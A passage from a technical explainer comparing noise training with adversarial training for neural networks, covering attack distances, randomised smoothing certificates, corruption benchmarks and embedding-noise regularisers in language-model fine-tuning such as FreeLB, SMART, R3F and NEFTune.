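|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Even training on noise as large as the whole range from black to white left the networks about as easy to attack as before, and it lowered accuracy by nine points. About 9% of all test images were correctly classified and safe from this attack after training without noise, compared with about 8% after training with the largest noise. This share rose for four of the nine pairs and fell for the other five. Noise from a Euclidean ball, matched in typical length, gave similar results, so the noise's exact distribution made little difference.

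In the last column, attacks grow longer as the noise grows, but the paper suggests that this could be a side effect of lower accuracy. The averages exclude misclassified images, and a less accurate network is more likely to misclassify images close to the boundary, which are the easiest to attack.

More surprisingly, the smallest noise nearly halved the average length of a successful attack. The noise may have made the networks more vulnerable, or it may have made the gradient a better guide to the boundary. In the second case, the ordinary networks were harder to attack only with this method. The attack tries a single direction, computed at the original image, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The study also didn't include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

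### How much noise would be enough?

A rough calculation fits most of these results. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each input also has standard deviation σ along any single direction, including the direction toward the nearest boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies 2σ away, about 98% of draws leave the label unchanged. Noise training should therefore do little to push a boundary much further away than 2σ.

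Uniform noise of at most 0.1 has σ = 0.058, so training on it affects only decision boundaries closer than about 0.12. Successful attacks on networks trained with this noise had an average length of 0.51, well outside that range. With noise of at most 1.0, σ is 0.58 and the range extends to about 1.2. The average attack length of 1.01 is consistent with this, though a change in which images were counted may also have contributed to the increase.

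The same reasoning gives an estimate for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, or 0.031 on the scale used here. In the networks that told aeroplanes from something else, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient was about 34 times its ℓ2 norm. For a linear score with the same ratio for its weights w, the adversary's effect is about 1.07‖w‖₂, and σ would have to be about 0.5 for that to be only two standard deviations of the noise's effect. That is close to the largest noise in the table, which had already reduced accuracy to 84%. In the 2014 experiment, the adversary's effect could be as much as 28 standard deviations of the effect of the ±0.25 noise, so it's not surprising that the noise did so little.

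By this estimate, noise should help when the attack is small and the images remain readable under heavy noise. Preble and colleagues found something like this on Fashion-MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.45 to the inputs protected the network against weak and moderate attacks about as well as their shaped noise in later layers did. At ε = 0.04, the shaped noise kept accuracy at about 70% under AutoPGD. An attack of that size can change a linear score by at most 1.12‖w‖₂, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation that the Gaussian noise gives the score. Against strong attacks, the shaped noise did better. Combining shaped noise with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 worked better than either alone, especially against strong attacks.

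Plain noise can therefore give real protection, though this network also had noise on its inputs at test time. Part of the benefit may come from the noise at test time and not from the training. (Classifying by a vote over many noisy copies can even yield a guarantee.)

Preble and colleagues compared adversarial training with shaped noise, but not with plain noise on the inputs. The version of adversarial training that beat shaped noise under PGD used 80% adversarial examples, and smaller shares gave less robustness. They repeated the noise experiments on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Shaped noise could again improve accuracy under attack, but they didn't test adversarial training on the transformer for comparison.

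RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes defences easier to compare by testing every entry against AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that includes AutoPGD and Square. In 2024, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with the budget of 8 was about 75%. The leading entries all built on adversarial training, usually with many computer-generated images, and none relied on noise training alone.

### What else changes inside the network

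Adversarial training also changes what a network responds to. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the weights of their maxout networks as small images. The weights looked diffuse after ordinary training, but more localised and easier to interpret after adversarial training. Their paper doesn't show the weights of the networks trained on noise.

Gong and colleagues measured a similar effect in saliency maps. They trained networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and calculated the Gini index of each map. This index is zero if all pixels matter equally and approaches 100% if a single pixel dominates. For an ℓ∞ adversary, they found:

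| Budget in training | Gini index of the maps | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 89.0% |
| 0.01 | 56.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.05 | 62.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.10 | 65.5% | 78.9% |

A small budget concentrated the maps and slightly improved clean accuracy. Larger budgets concentrated them further but cost up to ten points of accuracy.

Noise has a weaker effect on the maps because its penalty does less to remove small slopes. The ℓ∞ adversary's penalty on absolute slopes pushes a slope of 0.01 towards zero as hard as a slope of 1, while the squared penalty from small noise pushes the smaller slope only a hundredth as hard as the larger one. Faint slopes spread over the background can therefore survive noise training, and they look like speckle on a map. This is consistent with the speckle that remained in the maps of the network that Gong and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise.

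A sparse map could still highlight the wrong pixels. Gong and colleagues tested this on artificial images in which they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. After ordinary training, 16% of the highlighted pixels were correct, and the maps highlighted 44% of all the correct pixels. After training with the ℓ∞ adversary, these figures were 31% and 65%. On Imagenette, they compared how well the pixels ranked most important predicted the class with how well those ranked least important did. The difference was larger after adversarial training, but it was largest at the smallest budget, so the sparsest maps were not the most informative.

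Gong and colleagues also tried adding a gradient penalty to the ordinary loss, which to first order should have the same effect as the adversary. But the resulting maps lacked the clear structure that adversarial training produced. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty.

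## What does training on noise do well?

Noise training is a weak defence against attacks, but a network's mistakes on noisy images are closely related to its adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that the two are the same phenomenon, and that adversarial examples lie about as close to an image as we should expect from the network's error rate under noise. If so, each kind of training should bring some of the benefits of the other.

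### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has the same spread in every direction, so a noisy copy crosses the boundary when a bell-curve draw exceeds r/σ standard deviations. If a share μ of the copies cross, then

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a bell curve has a share μ of its area. For μ = 1%, that point is −2.33. A network that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 therefore has an error only 0.23 away from the clean image.

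In the 150,528 dimensions of a common ImageNet input, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, which is 167 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions its typical length would be 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than a typical noisy copy. Pushing the boundary out by lowering the error rate is hard. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away, and ImageNet photographs still look almost unchanged at that distance.

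To test the formula on real networks, they found the σ at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for its nearest error with PGD. Most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and after both ordinary and noise training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with errors further away than its performance in noise predicted. (PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.)

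One of their examples shows that the error rate for one wrong class can't be used in the formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. With σ = 0.08, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle", which puts the poodle boundary at a distance of about 0.25. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.19. But an attack that could choose any wrong class found an image at 0.024 that the model classified as "indri", a kind of lemur.

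The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape, including curved ones. If the error rate in noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, so a network can resist small perturbations of clean images and still do badly in noise.

Ford and colleagues found that a network Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially on MNIST was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to threshold its inputs, treating each pixel as either black or white. With a threshold at one half, a change of 0.3 never turns a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 turns about 5% of black pixels white, which would be about thirty pixels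 in a typical image.

This also limits a useful test they propose, which is to check whether a defence improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. Several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing or randomly resizing the image, had seemed to work only because they hid the gradient from the attacker. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so the test would have raised suspicion without an attack. But the MNIST network would also have failed the test, even though it really did resist small perturbations.

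### How much each method gives of the other

On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with one they trained on Gaussian noise. Both methods moved the decision boundary further from the test images and increased the amount of noise the network could tolerate, but noise training increased the tolerance more, while adversarial training moved the boundary further. Ford and colleagues describe the effect of noise training on resistance to small perturbations as moderate.

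They attribute most of adversarial training's gain on CIFAR-10 to its lower error rate in noise, which is one reading of the data. The formula links the two measurements but doesn't show which causes the other. Adversarial training could instead push the boundary outwards, which would lower the error rate in noise as a side effect.

Noise training has trouble getting the error rate low enough because what it learns about noisy training images carries over poorly to noisy test images. These are the accuracies of CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at the same noise level:

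| σ | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

After a network was trained on noise with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under that noise. If the decision boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

More data might make noise training a much better defence. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task in which they could approximate training on unlimited data and knew the true boundary between the classes. Restricting attacks to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect without that restriction, and the remaining errors tended to lie near the true boundary, where images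 were hard to classify anyway. The result is encouraging for noise training, but it comes from a single artificial task, and datasets of natural photographs are limited.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses the same formula to prove that a classifier is robust. It replaces the network's single answer with a vote. The program makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class receives at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

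R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

in ℓ2 norm can change the winner. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. This is Ford and colleagues' distance again, with p = 1 − μ. There it estimated where a network's boundary lies, and here it is a proven minimum for the vote.

The proof looks for the network whose vote would suffer most. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies of an image vote "cat", and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The cat vote falls fastest if all the dissenting inputs lie on the side towards which the cloud is moving, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that network the share of cat votes becomes

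Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below the given point. With σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.3 leaves the cat with 87% of the votes, and a shift of 0.58 leaves it with 50%. Every other network with the same initial vote loses fewer, so "cat" still wins within that distance.

Cohen and colleagues also give a formula that uses the runner-up's share of the votes, which can certify a larger radius when there are many classes. If the winner has 70% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, this formula gives a radius of 0.23 at σ = 0.25, while the simpler one gives 0.13.

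The theorem makes no assumption about the network, and its guarantee covers only the vote. At σ = 0.25, noise in an ImageNet input has a typical length of 97, so the chance that a noisy copy falls within 0.58 of the original is practically zero. The network's answers inside that small ball have no effect on the vote. It could be wrong on the clean image and everywhere else within the certified radius, and the vote would still be right and provably stable. Anyone who certifies the vote and then deploys the bare network has no guarantee. (Attacks on noise-trained networks that answer without voting can therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem.)

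Noise training is needed because the radius is useful only if the network classifies most of the noisy copies correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, since natural photographs almost never contain so much noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same σ as in the vote.

### What the guarantee costs

A program can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was wrong. This took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program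 gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%.

Their results on ImageNet are below. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same vote | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
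| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which destroys more of the image. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, this shows only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however robust the vote really is.

### Adversarial training for the vote

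Noise training and adversarial training work well together here. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) kept the vote and the certificate of Cohen and colleagues but changed how they trained the network. For each training image, they draw between one and eight samples of noise. They then use gradient steps to move the image, within an ℓ2 budget, to minimize the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class across the noisy copies. Finally, they train the network on the noisy copies of the moved image.

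The attack has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.8. Averaging the two losses instead gives 3.5, nearly all of it from the second copy. If the second probability rose to 0.01, the average of the losses would drop to 2.4, although the vote would hardly change. Cohen and colleagues tried attacks that averaged the losses and found them ineffective.

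The new training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were larger:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise training | Noise and adversarial training | The same, with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% | 16% |

The extra data, ImageNet photographs for pre-training and unlabelled images, helped mainly at small radii. Each figure comes from the best of several trained networks. Salman and colleagues had many more networks to choose from than Cohen and colleagues, which probably exaggerates their advantage a little. But their method also did better at each noise level, and selection alone is unlikely to produce gains of 12 to 16 points. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

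Ordinary adversarial training made the network itself resistant to attack, but the vote's certified accuracy was noticeably lower at every radius. The attack used in training has to target whatever gives the final answer, which here is the vote.

These figures date from 2019. Later methods have certified more, some by passing each noisy copy through a denoising network before classifying it.

### Why the certificate shrinks under an ℓ∞ budget

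An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes each of d inputs by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so a vote with an ℓ2 radius of R is safe against ℓ∞ perturbations only up to R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius, up from a previous best of 63.8%, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%.

At the more usual budget of 8, the required radius is 1.74. The nearest row of the table, at 1.75, shows 24% for noise combined with adversarial training and 10% for noise training alone. The leading RobustBench entries reach about 75% under attack at this budget, but that accuracy isn't proven, so part of the gap comes from requiring a proof.

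R/√d is the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify from vote shares under Gaussian noise alone, so a better conversion between the norms wouldn't help. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than R, there is some network that has exactly the same vote shares on the original image but whose winner changes when the perturbation is added.

For a 224×224 ImageNet input, a budget of 8 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Since 100,000 copies certify at most 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise because a network can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging 7×7 blocks would reduce σ from 3.2 to 0.46, but the resulting picture would still be very noisy and only 32×32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The network would have to choose the correct class out of 1,000 from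 roughly that much information, for nearly every copy.

### Damage from the ordinary world

Most images that confuse a deployed classifier have no attacker behind them. Cameras produce noise and blur, and fog or compression can spoil a picture. Researchers measure resistance to such damage with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, versions of the usual test sets with about 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues tested both training methods on CIFAR-10-C. Grouping their results by the kind of damage gives these average accuracies:

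| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 kinds) | 58.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Blur (5 kinds) | 74.6% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| Weather and brightness (3 kinds) | 89.2% | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| Contrast, distortion, pixelation, JPEG | 82.1% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| All 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, which exclude Gaussian noise, the two methods are almost level. Noise training keeps up because of the three kinds of noise in the set, which closely resemble its training noise. On the other twelve corruptions it averages 79.4%, below the ordinary network's 80.7%, while adversarial training averages 81.8%. Increasing the training noise to σ = 0.4 lowered the overall average to 74.7%, which is worse than training without noise.

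Both methods make a network less accurate than ordinary training does on images with very little contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise training. A plausible reason is that both methods teach a network to ignore small differences between pixels, which are the only differences left in a low-contrast image.

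On ImageNet-C, noise training helped more widely. Training an Inception v3 network with σ of up to 0.4 raised its average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% over the eleven corruptions other than Gaussian noise that Ford and colleagues could apply directly. The average excluding the other two kinds of noise still rose from 46.4% to 49.4%, although accuracy fell on fog and contrast. The researchers had no strongly robust ImageNet network for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment how adversarial training would have done.

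The robustness gained from training on noise can also be narrow. The noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when the program added the noise directly. On the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, it classified only 10% correctly. JPEG compression changes the noise in ways people can hardly see, but those changes removed most of the benefit of the training.

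Gaussian noise may not be the best choice even for random damage. In *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) compared it with heavy-tailed noise, which changes most values very little and a few by a large amount. They used four datasets: two of images, one of heartbeat recordings and one of hand movements from Brazilian sign language. Networks trained on heavy-tailed noise did better than those trained on Gaussian noise when the test data contained sudden spikes, and generally did no worse on clean data or under Gaussian noise. The advantage was smaller for images, probably because pixels can't go beyond black and white, which limits the largest changes.

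Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Rusak and colleagues, in which training on carefully tuned additive noise beat most existing defences against common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also learned the noise distribution instead of fixing it in advance. This borrows part of the idea of adversarial training, but the search chooses one distribution for all images, while an attack chooses a perturbation for each image.

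### The price in clean accuracy

Noise training usually lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it fell from 75.9% without noise to 75.5% at σ = 0.1, 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and 72.4% at σ = 0.8. Adversarial training tends to lower it much more, by about eight to ten points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues and of Robey and colleagues. As in the example with many weak features, an adversarially trained network has to do without any feature that an adversary can make useless, even if random noise barely disturbs that feature.

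Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a well-known exception. It trains on clean and adversarial images together but gives each kind its own batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using averages over the images. The layers are separate because clean and adversarial images have different averages. With separate layers, training on adversarial images raised clean accuracy on ImageNet.

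Wiemann and colleagues keep clean and noisy images apart in time. Their interleaved schedule trains on clean images for several passes through the data, then on noisy images for one pass, and repeats. Because a sudden switch to noise can produce very large or very small updates, they rescale each noisy update to 0.4 times the size of recent clean ones. The method needs no additional passes through the network. These are the error rates without and with interleaved noise, averaged over five runs:

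| Network and data | Noise | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 25.7 → 24.9 | 52.6 → 47.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Impulse | 25.7 → 24.8 | 52.6 → 49.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Gaussian | 25.8 → 25.5 | 89.1 → 88.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Impulse | 25.8 → 25.1 | 89.1 → 87.3 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Gaussian | 20.1 → 19.5 | 69.5 → 66.1 |
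| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Impulse | 20.1 → 20.0 | 69.5 → 67.7 |

The gains on clean images are small, and some are no larger than the measurement uncertainty, but all six are positive. The gains on corrupted images are clearer and don't come only from noisy test images. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise in training lowered the error on the other corruptions from 47.1% to 43.2%. It also lowered the vision transformer's error on ImageNet-R, a test set of unusual renditions of familiar objects, from 55.9% to 53.8%.

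Wiemann and colleagues suggest that noisy phases push the network out of narrow solutions that fit the training images too closely, while clean phases restore the details. They compared training schedules using impulse noise on 65% of pixels, with only one run per schedule. Alternating between noisy and clean phases did better on clean images than training on clean images alone. It also did better on noisy images than training on noisy images alone, provided that training stopped during a noisy phase.

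The factor that scales the noisy updates controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to corruption. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, raising the factor from 0.4 to 2.0 lowered the corruption error from 47.5% to 43.5% but raised the clean error from 24.9% to 26.9%, above that of the network trained without noise. So the gain in clean accuracy depends on keeping the factor small.

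Other random changes to the images can protect against corruption far better than noise does. AugMix, which blends several randomly edited versions of each image, lowered the corruption error on CIFAR-100 to 36.9% by itself, and adding interleaved Gaussian noise lowered it to 35.3%. Noise improved most, but not all, of the other methods that Wiemann and colleagues combined it with. For the vision transformer, adding impulse noise to Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, raised the clean error from 19.9% to 20.3%. They didn't include an adversarially trained network, so their results don't directly compare AdvProp with interleaved noise.

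## Do the same results hold for language models?

Text can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, because replacing even one word may change the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore perturb the numbers that a network computes from the words. A language model first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table to get its embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Later layers turn these vectors into new ones, called hidden activations. Embeddings and hidden activations are both continuous, so noise and gradient-based searches work on them much as they do on pixels.

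Setting a budget is harder for text than for images, because pixels have a fixed range but a model can change its embeddings during training. If it multiplied them all by 100, a perturbation of fixed length would hardly matter, although the model would be no smoother. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, prevented this by rescaling the embeddings so that each of their numbers has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, measured over the whole text. The film reviews in their main dataset average 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so a typical review is a vector with a Euclidean length of about 247. A budget of 5, which worked well, is about 2% of that.

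A perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so an attacker who can only type text can't produce one. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method only as a regulariser and measured its error on unperturbed text.

### Text classification with a random control

Miyato and colleagues call random noise "a far weaker regularizer" than adversarial training, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. To test this, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise.

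Their network was an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, and they first trained it to predict the next word. It then learned to classify reviews from IMDB, a film website, as positive or negative, using 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews. A second task, DBpedia, was to sort Wikipedia pages into 14 categories, with no unlabelled pages. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the review experiment with new code. These are the clean errors:

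| Training | IMDB, 2016 | IMDB, 2018 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% | 7.05% | 0.90% |
| Noise, labelled texts | 7.20% | 6.74% | 0.85% |
| Adversarial, labelled texts | 6.21% | 6.12% | 0.79% |
| Noise, labelled and unlabelled texts | 6.78% | 6.44% | – |
| Virtual adversarial (VAT) | 5.91% | 5.69% | 0.76% |

In every column, noise improved results less than adversarial training did. With labels only, noise achieved 16% of adversarial training's improvement on IMDB in 2016 and 33% in 2018. When training also used unlabelled reviews, noise achieved 41% and 45% of VAT's improvement, close to the 43% for random directions on CIFAR-10 with all labels.

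The random noise and the adversarial perturbations may have differed in length. Miyato and colleagues describe scaling the noise on each word's embedding, while the limit on the adversarial perturbation applied to the whole text. If every word received noise of the full length, the total noise in an average review would be about 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. Training on noise would then have done worse than adversarial training even though the noise was much larger.

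Adversarial training also moved the embeddings of "good" and "bad" further apart than noise training did. The two words occur in similar sentences, so a network trained to predict the next word gives them similar embeddings. After ordinary training on the reviews, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". It was sixth after noise training, 19th after adversarial training and 21st after VAT. Words with opposite meanings have to be far apart for the classifier to withstand an adversary, because otherwise a small change to the embedding of a positive word can make it match that of a negative one.

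VAT can also fail on text. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, Miyato and colleagues found that VAT alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Adding adversarial training on the labelled snippets lowered it to 16.6%. They suspect that VAT's penalty on millions of unlabelled texts outweighed what the network could learn from fewer than 10,000 labelled ones, making its predictions more stable but less accurate.

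In their 2024 comparison, Lee and colleagues saw a similar failure with even less data. They trained four kinds of network on four datasets, with only 600 to 1,400 labelled texts in each. In the supervised tests, adversarial training raised accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. But VAT lowered a convolutional network's accuracy at classifying restaurant reviews from 81% to 57–58% in the two settings with the least unlabelled text. Guessing gives 50%. Adding adversarial training on the labelled reviews raised the network's accuracy to at least 85%.

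Their random method was the Π-Model, applied to randomly changed copies of each text. VAT beat it in 11 of the 16 combinations when unlabelled text was most plentiful, and in nine when it was scarcest. Lee and colleagues found that the random changes, which hid words or switched their order, had little effect. Much of the Π-Model's gain may instead come from a term, shared with VAT, that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled texts.

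### The dispute over fine-tuning

By 2019, most work on language tasks started from a large network already trained on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning means training this network a little further on a specific task, often with only a few thousand examples, so overfitting is a serious risk.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial perturbations to the embeddings during fine-tuning. The method starts from random noise and takes several gradient steps to raise the loss on the correct label. At each step it also computes the gradient for the model's parameters, and it updates the model with the average of these gradients. The first gradient is computed with only random noise added, so with three steps, a third of each update is noise training. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but FreeLB raised accuracy on all eight tasks in the paper's main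 comparison.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same penalty as VAT, but sums the KL divergences in both directions. It also penalises each update for moving the model's predictions too far from its recent ones.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, then removed the search. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's divergence penalty but computes it at a random point:

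J(θ, x, y) + λ · [ D(p(x)‖p(x + z)) + D(p(x + z)‖p(x)) ],

where x is now the text's embeddings, z is Gaussian or uniform noise and λ sets the strength. It drops the second part of SMART too. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, an ordinary update costs 3 units, an R3F update 4, and a SMART or FreeLB update at least 6.

All three groups fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a network with 356 million parameters, on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. These scores come from their papers:

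| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| RTE (the same question, little data) | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 88.5 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

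On these figures, R3F equals or beats SMART on every task except RTE, where it scores 3.5 points lower. The RTE test used here has only 277 examples, so that gap is about ten answers.

But the R3F column gives the best of ten runs, while FreeLB's scores are medians of five. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. FreeLB's standard deviation on CoLA was 0.9, so taking the best run could add over a point, far more than R3F's lead of 0.1 on that task. Aghajanyan and colleagues also report medians, which are fairer to compare. R3F's median was slightly above SMART's on MNLI (91.10 against 90.85) but below it on SST-2 (96.2 against 96.6). Ordinary fine-tuning with longer training and a corrected optimiser had a higher median on SST-2 than either, at 96.9.

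The evidence for R3F is stronger when the measure is how well a network keeps its general knowledge. Fine-tuning can damage that knowledge, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call representational collapse. They fine-tuned a network on SST-2, froze it and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or a close variant of it did best on every task, and both did consistently better than SMART. So noise can match an adversarial search in fine-tuning with less computation, but the claim that it does better on the fine-tuning task itself rests on small differences. Later researchers sometimes took that claim as settled. For example, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) cites R3F's reported lead as its reason for leaving SMART and FreeLB out of its comparison.

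### Do the perturbations matter in fine-tuning?

SMART lets each embedding number change by at most 0.00001, and R3F's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.00001. A text of 100 word pieces has 102,400 embedding numbers in RoBERTa-large, so both perturbations are at most about 0.003 long. Although the perturbations are close to equal in size, the penalties should be very different. For two classes and small perturbations, the ratio of SMART's penalty to R3F's is (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², where g is the slope of the prediction with respect to the embeddings. If the slope is spread fairly evenly across the embedding numbers, SMART's penalty is tens of thousands of times as large as R3F's. The penalty weights tried for the two methods covered similar ranges, up to 5 in both cases, so they can't offset this difference.

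Dropout, which stays on during fine-tuning, may explain why such unequal penalties give nearly the same results. If the clean and perturbed passes switch off different random units, the two predictions will differ even without any perturbation. Both penalties would then mainly train the network to give consistent answers under dropout, and the direction of a tiny change to the embeddings would hardly matter. This is an inference from the published settings. Running R3F with the noise set to zero would test it.

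SMART's ablation, which used the smaller BERT-base network, suggests that the search isn't essential on every task. On RTE, the full method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. It still reached 70.8% without the adversarial penalty, a difference of one test example, and 71.2% without the limit on updates, so either part alone was enough for nearly all of the gain. On MNLI, however, the adversarial penalty provided most of the improvement. The full method gained 1.1 points, compared with 0.3 without the penalty.

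FreeLB provides indirect evidence that the direction of the perturbation can matter. Its gradient steps are less accurate if dropout changes between them, because each step then attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping the dropped units fixed, instead of changing them at every step, raised the median score from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE and from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA. The scores varied by about a point between runs, so the effect on CoLA is more convincing than the one on RTE.

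### Noise in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, so that a model learns to answer questions instead of merely continuing text. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to the embeddings at this stage. For a text of L word pieces with d numbers each, they draw every number uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiply it by

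α / √(Ld).

The whole perturbation then has a typical length of α/√3, or 2.9 when α = 5, regardless of the text's length. That is roughly 900 times the length of R3F's noise on a text of 100 word pieces, though the two models' embeddings differ in scale. The noise is still too small to turn one word into another. At the levels used in the experiments, every perturbed embedding remained closest to its original word.

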